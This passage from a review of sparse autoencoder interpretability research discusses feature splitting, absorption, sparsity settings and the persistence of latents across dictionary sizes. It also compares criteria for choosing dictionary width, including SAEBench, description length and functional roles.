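To explain splitting, Peng and colleagues describe a latent that combines several atoms as a molecule. Suppose a network has atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog", where the last two occur only together with "pet". Which latents are best depends on how many the dictionary can spare for this family. If all strengths are 1 and cats and dogs are equally common, the options are:

| Latents available | What they stand for | Active on a cat text | Squared error | Does one latent fire on both cats and dogs? |
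|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "pet" with some "cat" and "dog" | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | "pet + cat", "pet + dog" | 1 | 0 | No |
| 3 | "pet", "cat", "dog" | 2 | 0 | Yes |

The single latent fires on every pet, so it looks like a "pet" feature, although its direction is slightly off. With two latents, the "pet" latent disappears, as is usual in feature splitting, but with three it comes back. Peng and colleagues call this mesoscale splitting because it affects only dictionaries of intermediate size.

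The table doesn't show why the parent returns in the last step. Two latents already reconstruct both kinds of text perfectly, with fewer active latents than three would need. If strengths were always 1, an SAE would do better to use the third latent for something else, so the parent's return depends on strengths varying. If "pet" and "cat" have independent strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single "pet + cat" latent leaves one-eighth of the squared length unexplained. Separate latents remove this error if the SAE is allowed to activate both.

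The third theorem extends recovery to families like this one, with a parent and two children, where exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. A large enough SAE with the right sparsity recovers all three members of the most common families. But even if the whole theory is right, it recovers only their firing patterns, because the directions in a strict hierarchy are not unique. If every labrador text is also a dog text, a dictionary can subtract half of the "dog" direction from its "labrador" latent and make the "dog" latent fire more strongly on labradors to compensate. The reconstruction and the inputs on which each latent fires stay the same.

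Absorption is the opposite change, in which the "labrador" latent takes over some of the "dog" direction and the "dog" latent fires less. The theorem excludes this by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent, so lowering the parent's activation in proportion to the child's would sometimes make the parent's activation negative. In the toy experiment where Chanin and colleagues saw complete absorption, parent and child had equal strengths. The two results are therefore compatible, but they leave open whether the strengths of parents and children in language models rise and fall together. If they do, absorption can survive in a dictionary of the right size.

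### Sparsity as a second setting

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that too low an L0 makes an SAE mix features even when its dictionary is exactly the right size. For example, an SAE with enough latents for "pet", "cat" and "dog" can't use them properly if it can activate only one at a time.

Their simplest test has five features at right angles, two of them active on average. The first feature tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. The researchers then started a second SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the first. When the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, this component was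 negative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" only because the two rarely occur together.

A larger test used 50 correlated features, with 11 active on average:

- At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature.
- At 18, it mixed some features but still had many correct latents.
- At 5, every latent was wrong to some extent.

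The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the 50 true features, also limited to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88. When L0 is too low, training for accurate reconstruction therefore leads away from the correct dictionary. Researchers who compare SAEs by their error at a given L0, as much of the field does, would also choose the wrong dictionary.

A low L0 early in training caused lasting errors. SAEs that started with an L0 of 20 and moved gradually down to 11 ended with the correct features, but those that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong ones.

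The mechanism resembles feature hedging in narrow dictionaries. *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a blog post on the same phenomenon, treats width and L0 as two separate limits, either of which can be too small. This helps to explain why enlarging a dictionary doesn't always stop splitting. If L0 stays too low, the SAE still can't activate a separate latent for every part of a compound at once, so it can use the extra latents to represent more compounds, which need fewer active latents.

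It also helps reconcile the atomic theory with Dorrell's result that splitting can continue indefinitely. Dorrell studied an L1 penalty, which falls with any reduction in total activation, while Peng and colleagues study a fixed limit on the number of active latents. Once that limit is high enough to include every atom present, a dictionary of atoms has no error, so merging atoms can't improve it. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that bounds in theories of superposition that seem to conflict often rest on different assumptions about the decoder, the feature values and the error allowed.

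Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking at the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. If latents contain pieces of the same features, their directions overlap more than they should. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way matched the one with the best sparse probing results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

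The similarity measure assumes that the true features are nearly at right angles to each other. If a network stores related features in overlapping directions, as it may do with "Einstein" and "Edison", the lowest similarity may not indicate the right L0. The agreement with sparse probing is reassuring because probing doesn't depend on this assumption.

Setting L0 correctly may not be enough either. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* attributes merging and splitting to the sparse-reconstruction objective itself, so they can arise even with unlimited data and perfect training. Whether they do depends on how the features occur in the data, which changing L0 doesn't affect.

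### Do latents persist as dictionaries grow?

Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, typically so that a search system can match questions with answers. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million of these vectors, doubling the dictionary size from 512 latents up to 131,072. The number of active latents, *k*, was 32 in the four smallest dictionaries, 64 in the next three and 128 in the two largest.

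If larger dictionaries add rarer atoms to a stable core, many latents in a small dictionary should have a match in every larger one. To test this, the researchers matched latents one to one between dictionaries, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They counted a latent as persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary.

At 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions persist in all five larger dictionaries. Matching latents by the correlation of their activations instead gives 59.7% and 66.4%. These results seriously challenge the idea that every increase in dictionary size replaces the whole set of features.

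The finding is compatible with the many novel latents in the stitching experiments, because a larger dictionary can keep most of the old latents and still add new ones.

Persistence varies a good deal with size and sparsity, as control experiments at three sizes show:

| Latents | Gemini, original *k* | Gemini, *k* = 128 | Nemotron, original *k* | Nemotron, *k* = 128 | Gemini, same size, new seed |
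|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

The last column gives the share of latents with a partner in a dictionary of the same size and sparsity trained from another random seed. At 32,768 latents, this share is only slightly higher than the persistence rate, so randomness in training may explain most of the failures to persist. At 512 latents, over 90% of latents reappear with a new seed but only about 60% persist. Many of the smallest dictionary's latents are therefore reproducible but specific to small dictionaries, as one would expect of molecules.

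The columns for *k* = 128 do not fully test constant sparsity, because *k* changed only for the smaller dictionary in each comparison. The last row is the only one where all the dictionaries have the same *k*, since the two larger ones already used 128. In that row, roughly 40% of the latents persist in both models.

Common latents are more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts. In Nemotron dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent is more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 82–92% of the time. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because common latents also get more training examples and might be more stable for that reason alone.

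The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the atoms common in both. Across five training sets, pairs of dictionaries with 16,384 latents shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%. This baseline is fairly easy to beat, because principal components can rotate freely whenever several directions have similar variances. The overlap between SAEs is still substantial, especially since some pairs had no datasets in common.

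### The latent for words that start with A

The boldest prediction is that parent features lost to splitting return in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues tested it on word prefixes, city geography and species classification. For each category, they chose the single latent that best identified it on half of the examples, then scored that latent on the other half. Average scores for both broad and narrow categories were highest in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

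Words that start with "a" show the predicted dip in the Gemini dictionaries. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter prefix on which the best "a" latent fires:

| Latents | *k* | ab– | ap– | as– | ah– |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% | 100% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% | 100% |

At 2,048 latents, the "a" latent misses most words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as". Separate latents for these prefixes cover most of them, and their directions each contain a sizeable "a" component. This is absorption, which the theory describes as a set of parent–child molecules. At 131,072 latents, the "a" latent again covers nearly all the words, even though the dictionary also has latents for the two-letter prefixes.

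The dip disappears when the smaller dictionaries also use *k* = 128. Peng and colleagues infer that splitting may result mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. This is good evidence that sparsity matters, but it weakens the evidence for an effect of dictionary size. In the main experiment, *k* quadrupled as the dictionary grew, so the parent's return could be due entirely to the increase in *k*. The control also skipped several sizes, including 2,048, so it could have missed a dip between the sizes it covered.

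The two kinds of control also give conflicting results. At 4,096 latents, raising *k* to 128 removes the dip for "a" but lowers persistence in both models. Perhaps a small dictionary needs a lower *k* because it has no latents for most of the rare atoms in a text. If so, the right sparsity depends on dictionary size, and one value may not suit every test.

The theory also predicts that related latents should point in less similar directions once the dictionary separates them from their common parent. If two latents of length one each contain 0.38 of the same parent direction and have nothing else in common, their cosine similarity is 0.38², or 0.144. That is also the median similarity among the latents for "a" prefixes at 32,768 latents. At 131,072, the median falls to 0.008. This fits the theory well, but *k* also doubled between these two dictionaries, so we can't tell whether the larger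 size or the weaker sparsity caused the drop.

Peng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues had found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. On the molecular account, these latents share a component for the San Francisco area, and the SAE's sparsity penalty was too strong. But the latents might instead be close because the network itself stores related places in similar directions.

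### Are the largest dictionary's latents atoms?

Peng and colleagues break molecules into atoms by using the latents of their largest Gemini dictionary as stand-ins for the atoms. For example, one latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary fires on the word "transform", on the *Transformers* films and on electrical transformers. Most of its direction is a sum of latents in the largest dictionary that represent these meanings separately. The larger dictionary is more specific here, but its latents may also be compounds that a still larger dictionary could break down further.

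Some latents in the largest dictionary look like compounds. The researchers extracted about 115,000 parent–child pairs from it by looking for latents that usually fire when a narrower one does. Some pairs form sensible chains, such as food, potatoes and hash browns, or music, jazz and John Coltrane. But the results also include a latent for questions about calories in fast food, alongside separate latents for fast food and for nutritional information. This looks much like the "blue square" latent that a dictionary of atoms should not need. It could be an atom if the model treats such questions as a distinct kind, but its presence in the largest dictionary doesn't establish that.

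Agreement between models would be better evidence, because a compound that suits one model's SAE might not suit another's. The largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries have about 11,000 latents with closely matching activations, or 8% of each dictionary. The matches include latents for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in computer code. Two models are unlikely to share such specific latents by chance, but both SAEs were trained on the same texts with the same method, so they could have merged some of the same features.

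### Embeddings and residual streams

Most of the evidence for splitting comes from activations inside language models, which have a vector for every token. Embeddings summarise whole texts, so they may not need to represent as much detail about individual tokens, and their features may be easier to separate. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next test.

Results suggest that persistence could be lower in language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two SAEs with 131,072 latents for a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents, although they differed only in their random seeds. Latents that don't reappear at the same size are unlikely to persist across sizes. The atomic theory could attribute the low figure to rare features or to a badly chosen *k*, and both explanations can be tested.

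The paper was published in October 2026, so other groups have had little time to respond to it. A decisive replication would train SAEs on one residual stream at many sizes, with several values of *k* and several seeds at each size. If parent features such as "starts with S" reappeared as the dictionary grew while *k* stayed the same, the cause would be size. If they reappeared only when *k* rose, the cause would be sparsity. If they did not reappear at any setting, the stable list found in embeddings would not extend to the activations that most SAE research is about.

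## On what grounds can a researcher choose a dictionary size?

Researchers using SAEs on language models have to pick a width without knowing whether a stable list of features exists. They can choose the width that works best for their task, the one that gives the shortest description of the activations, or the one whose latents have separate functions in the network. Each criterion rules out some dictionaries but also requires a further decision.

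### The best width for a task

Leask and colleagues advise trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task, such as probing, steering or making a model forget something. They add that their methods do not identify the right size for a task.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared widths on a range of tasks. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven types, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and scored them on eight measures. They also scored public Gemma Scope SAEs with up to about a million latents. For SAEs without a nested design, the main trends were:

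| Measure | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's predictions with reconstructed activations | Better |
| How well a language model can describe single latents | Better |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | Little change |
| Absorption | Worse |
| Removing a bias from a classifier | Worse for most types |
| Removing one class without harming others | Worse in Gemma Scope |

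No single width is best for every task. A wide dictionary is better for accurate reconstruction, and a narrow one is usually better for removing a concept by turning off a few latents. Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the measures into a single score, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

The removal tests normally turn off 20 latents. If a concept has split into 60 equally important latents, turning off 20 removes only a third of it, so a fixed number could put wide dictionaries at a disadvantage. Karvonen and colleagues therefore repeated the bias test with 5 to 500 latents. Most types of SAE still did worse at the larger width, although the type with the lowest scores to begin with, SAEs with an L1 penalty, improved. They suspect that splitting or absorption scatters concepts over too many latents.

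Two features of the benchmark make the trends harder to interpret. First, every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens, so at equal L0 a latent in the largest dictionaries had about one-sixteenth as many activations to learn from as one in the smallest. Some of the decline may come from too little training. Second, in the description test, a language model has to pick out the passages that activate a latent from a set of 14, ten of which are random. A passage about a narrow topic is easy to tell from random text, so narrow latents may score well even if the network has no matching feature.

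The benchmark also covers only concepts for which researchers have labels, so the best width for detecting professions may not be the best for finding concepts nobody has thought of. A high score doesn't show that an SAE has found the units the network itself uses, since simpler methods outperform SAEs on several of the tasks.

### The shortest description

Reconstruction alone can't determine the width, because it is perfect when every data point has its own latent.

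Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a criterion that also charges for width. They apply the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that gives the shortest description of the data. Imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. You first send the decoder, and then, for each token, you list the active latents and their strengths. With *D* latents, it takes $\log_2 D$ bits to name one. If a strength takes *B* bits, the cost per token is at most about

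$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Identifying one of 16,384 latents takes 14 bits. If recording its activation strength takes another 8, each active latent takes 22 bits, and a token with 40 active latents takes 880. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to each identifier, so each active latent then takes 23 bits. The average description gets shorter only if the larger dictionary can reach the same reconstruction error with an average of fewer than 38.3 active latents per token, a drop of more than 4.3%.

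The two Gemma Scope SAEs from the stitching experiments have these sizes. By Leask and colleagues' figures, L0 falls from 43.4 in the smaller SAE to 41.5 in the larger, or 4.4%, and both need about 955 bits per token. The larger one also has a lower error (1.59 against 1.72), so it does better on this criterion, before counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself. In their GPT-2 series, L0 never falls by more than 2.3% when the dictionary size doubles, but the error keeps falling, so the figures don't identify a best size. Finding one would require SAEs tuned to the same error. The researcher has to set this error level by hand, and a stricter level could lead to a different choice of width.

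At ordinary sizes, the dictionary itself takes few bits per token to describe. For GPT-2 Small, 16,384 extra latents with 768 numbers each, at 8 bits per number, add about 100 million bits, or a third of a bit for each of the 300 million tokens that Leask and colleagues used for training. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the bits needed for the dictionary as negligible for large datasets.

The bits needed to send the dictionary are not negligible if the dictionary grows with the data. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider an extreme dictionary with an entry for every activation and calculate that it would take 13,993 bits per token, compared with 1,405 for an ordinary GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. The larger figure assumes an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. It also multiplies the bits for the name by the bits for the strength, whereas their formula adds them, which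 would give about 2,006. A dictionary that listed only 300 million observed activations would need 28 bits for a name and 7 for a strength. It is still ruled out, because sending the dictionary would take 5,376 bits per token, as many as sending the activations directly.

The criterion does limit the merging of features. With an efficient code, the average cost of reporting whether something with probability *p* is present is

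$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Suppose "blue" and "square" are each present in 10% of inputs, and their strengths don't vary. Describing them with two separate latents takes 0.938 bits per input. Adding a "blue square" latent that replaces the other two when both features are present lengthens the description to 0.954 bits if the features are independent, but shortens it to 0.859 bits if half of all blue things are square. An L1 penalty would favour adding the latent in both cases. The description-length rule favours it only in the second, but the rule depends on how often features occur together in the text and doesn't depend on what the network does with them.

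Ayonrinde and colleagues also show that the criterion can favour keeping a broad latent active. A code in which "bird" can appear only after "animal" takes fewer bits than one with separate entries for birds and for all other animals. But it uses more active latents, so a sparsity penalty would favour the separate entries.

They tested the criterion on the handwritten digits in MNIST by comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones learned nearly complete digits. A dictionary of intermediate width, whose latents looked like pen strokes, gave the shortest description. The result is encouraging, but these SAEs were trained on images, not on a network's activations, and a language model's activations may not have such a clear optimum.

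Later work suggests that description length may favor small blocks of directions over single directions as the basic units. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses description length to compare dictionaries for DINOv3, an image model. Some of these dictionaries group directions into small blocks that switch on together. At a fixed error, the block dictionaries gave shorter descriptions than an ordinary SAE at every width and sparsity level tested, and blocks of two to four directions worked best. This fits the evidence that some features lie on curves or surfaces, where one name could cover several directions.

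*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty to the training loss based on each dictionary entry's largest activation anywhere in the data. An entry that never fires adds no penalty, so training can drop entries that lower the rest of the loss by less than their penalty. This could remove the need to train and compare many dictionaries, but the researcher still has to choose how heavily to weight the penalty against reconstruction error.

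The shortest description may not match the network's computation. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite the many latents for the letter "P" in different contexts as an example of wasteful splitting. Bricken and colleagues concluded from the same latents that the network represents "P" separately in each context. If Bricken and colleagues are right, removing the narrower latents would shorten the description by leaving out a distinction that the network makes.

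### Latents that do separate work

A researcher could instead keep two latents apart only if the network uses them differently. The base64 latents for letters and digits would pass this test because they support different predictions. Latents for two dog breeds would fail it if changing either had the same effect on everything the model does. This criterion bases the choice of dictionary size on how the network uses the latents, but the researcher still has to decide how different the effects must be and which texts to use in the test.

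Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, look for such roles in the model's weights. An attention head takes information from earlier tokens according to how well their "keys" match the current token's "query". Liu and Deng calculate how each latent's decoder direction would affect the queries and keys in the next layer, then simulate how each latent's attention would be divided among all the latents in the dictionary. A latent is a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, ten latents receive more than 95% of its attention.

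Interventions support this classification. In every layer Liu and Deng tested, setting a specialist to zero typically changed the head's attention at least 43 times as much as doing the same to a non-specialist with a decoder direction of similar length. But this shows only that these latents have an effect at the chosen width, and broader or narrower versions might pass the same test.

The share of specialists averaged 54% in SAEs with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 9B, but only 10% in SAEs with 32,768 latents for Llama 3.1 8B. Liu and Deng suggest feature splitting as one of several possible reasons for the difference. If a larger SAE splits a direction **x** with attention score *s* into α**x** and (1 − α)**x**, the first part has a score of only α*s*.

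Attention depends exponentially on the score, so this dilution could have a large effect. Suppose a latent has a score of 14 with one target latent and 0 with the other 32,767. The target then gets 97% of the first latent's attention. If splitting halves the score to 7, the share falls to 3%.

However, the derivation leaves out a normalisation step in Liu and Deng's method, which would cancel a pure change in length. Dilution can still occur if splitting changes the direction. For example, a narrow latent might combine the broad direction with an equally large, unrelated component at right angles to it. After normalisation, its score would be 71% of the original, and the target's share of attention would fall from 97% to 38%, so the latent would no longer count as a specialist.

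The comparison between Gemma and Llama doesn't show that dilution occurred, because the models and their SAEs differ in more than dictionary size. The larger dictionary also can't explain the gap just by making the same number of specialists a smaller percentage, because the numbers differ, at about 8,800 latents per layer in Gemma and 3,200 in Llama. A better test would score SAEs of several widths on the same layer of one model. The share also depends on the threshold. Lowering it from 95% to 25% raises Llama's share from 10% to 29%.

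If dilution occurs, choosing the width with the highest share of specialists would favour small dictionaries. Researchers could correct for this by combining the scores of related latents, but deciding which latents belong together is much the same problem as choosing a granularity.

Parameter decomposition, as Shi and colleagues describe it, splits the trained weights themselves into components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) looks for components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. This could avoid some splitting, because a distinction in the text shouldn't produce separate components if the same weights handle both cases. But the researcher still has to choose the maximum number of components and how strongly to favor using few of them. A poor choice could again merge or divide the network's mechanisms.

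### Several maps or one correct list?

Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and say that different sizes offer different granularities. Similarly, a road map and a hiking map of the same area can both be accurate but suit different journeys. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist. They credit their example of coloured shapes to Lewis Smith's 2024 essay *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, which questions whether a network's computation consists entirely of discrete features.

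Peng and colleagues defend the opposing view, that the network has a fixed list of atoms and a good dictionary recovers it. Their list can include both "pet" and "cat", so it is compatible with evidence that a network uses broad and narrow concepts together. On their view, a small dictionary can still be useful, but if it merges "pet" with "cat", the merged latent is an approximation and not an equally correct unit.

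The map analogy doesn't justify every dictionary. A less detailed map leaves out small roads, but it shouldn't leave gaps in a motorway. The latent for words that start with S has such a gap when it fails to fire on "short", because the model uses the broad feature there too. Someone who accepts several levels of detail can still reject this latent.

The *SAEBench* results support the view that different tasks need different dictionaries, but they are weak evidence against a fixed list of features. Wide dictionaries may do badly at removing concepts because of absorption, which is a fault in the method. A stronger test would compare how well different dictionaries predict the effects of interventions on many unrelated behaviours. If one dictionary predicted nearly all of them best, that would suggest its units are special. If the best dictionary still varied with the behaviour after researchers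 had corrected for absorption, that would strengthen the case for several equally good descriptions.

### What a chosen width means for results

A model may represent a concept even if the SAE has no latent for it. If the frequency rule of Templeton and colleagues extends to a dictionary with 16,384 live latents, concepts that occur less than about once in 16,000 tokens will usually have no latent. Before concluding that a concept is absent from the model, a researcher should try a wider dictionary or, if labelled examples are available, a probe.

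The number of latents about a topic depends on the dictionary as well as the model, so it doesn't measure how many features the model has for that topic. For the same model, one dictionary can have eleven latents about San Francisco and another only two. Comparing topics within a single dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because common topics tend to get more latents. Comparing models is even harder unless their SAEs have the same width and sparsity and were trained on similar text, and even then the same settings may suit one model better than the other.

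Circuit diagrams, which show how latents influence one another and the model's output, also depend on width. Suppose a broad latent has an average effect of 1 on some output, and a larger SAE replaces it with ten latents that fire on different inputs. Averaged over all inputs, each has an effect of 0.1. A diagram that leaves out effects below 0.2 would omit the whole mechanism, even though each narrow latent has its full effect when it fires. With a lower cut-off, the diagram would show ten paths where the network might have a single mechanism. Grouping latents with similar effects before applying the cut-off would reduce this problem.

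Researchers can also repeat an analysis at another width. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports that changes in script affected the latents of Gemma 3 27B most, followed by changes in wording, then language, then meaning. The main analysis used SAEs with about 16,000 latents, and a repeat with 262,000 gave nearly identical results. This is good evidence that the finding doesn't depend on a particular width in that range.

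A finding about a single latent is harder to repeat, because the researcher first has to find the latent's counterparts in the other dictionary, where it may have split or merged.
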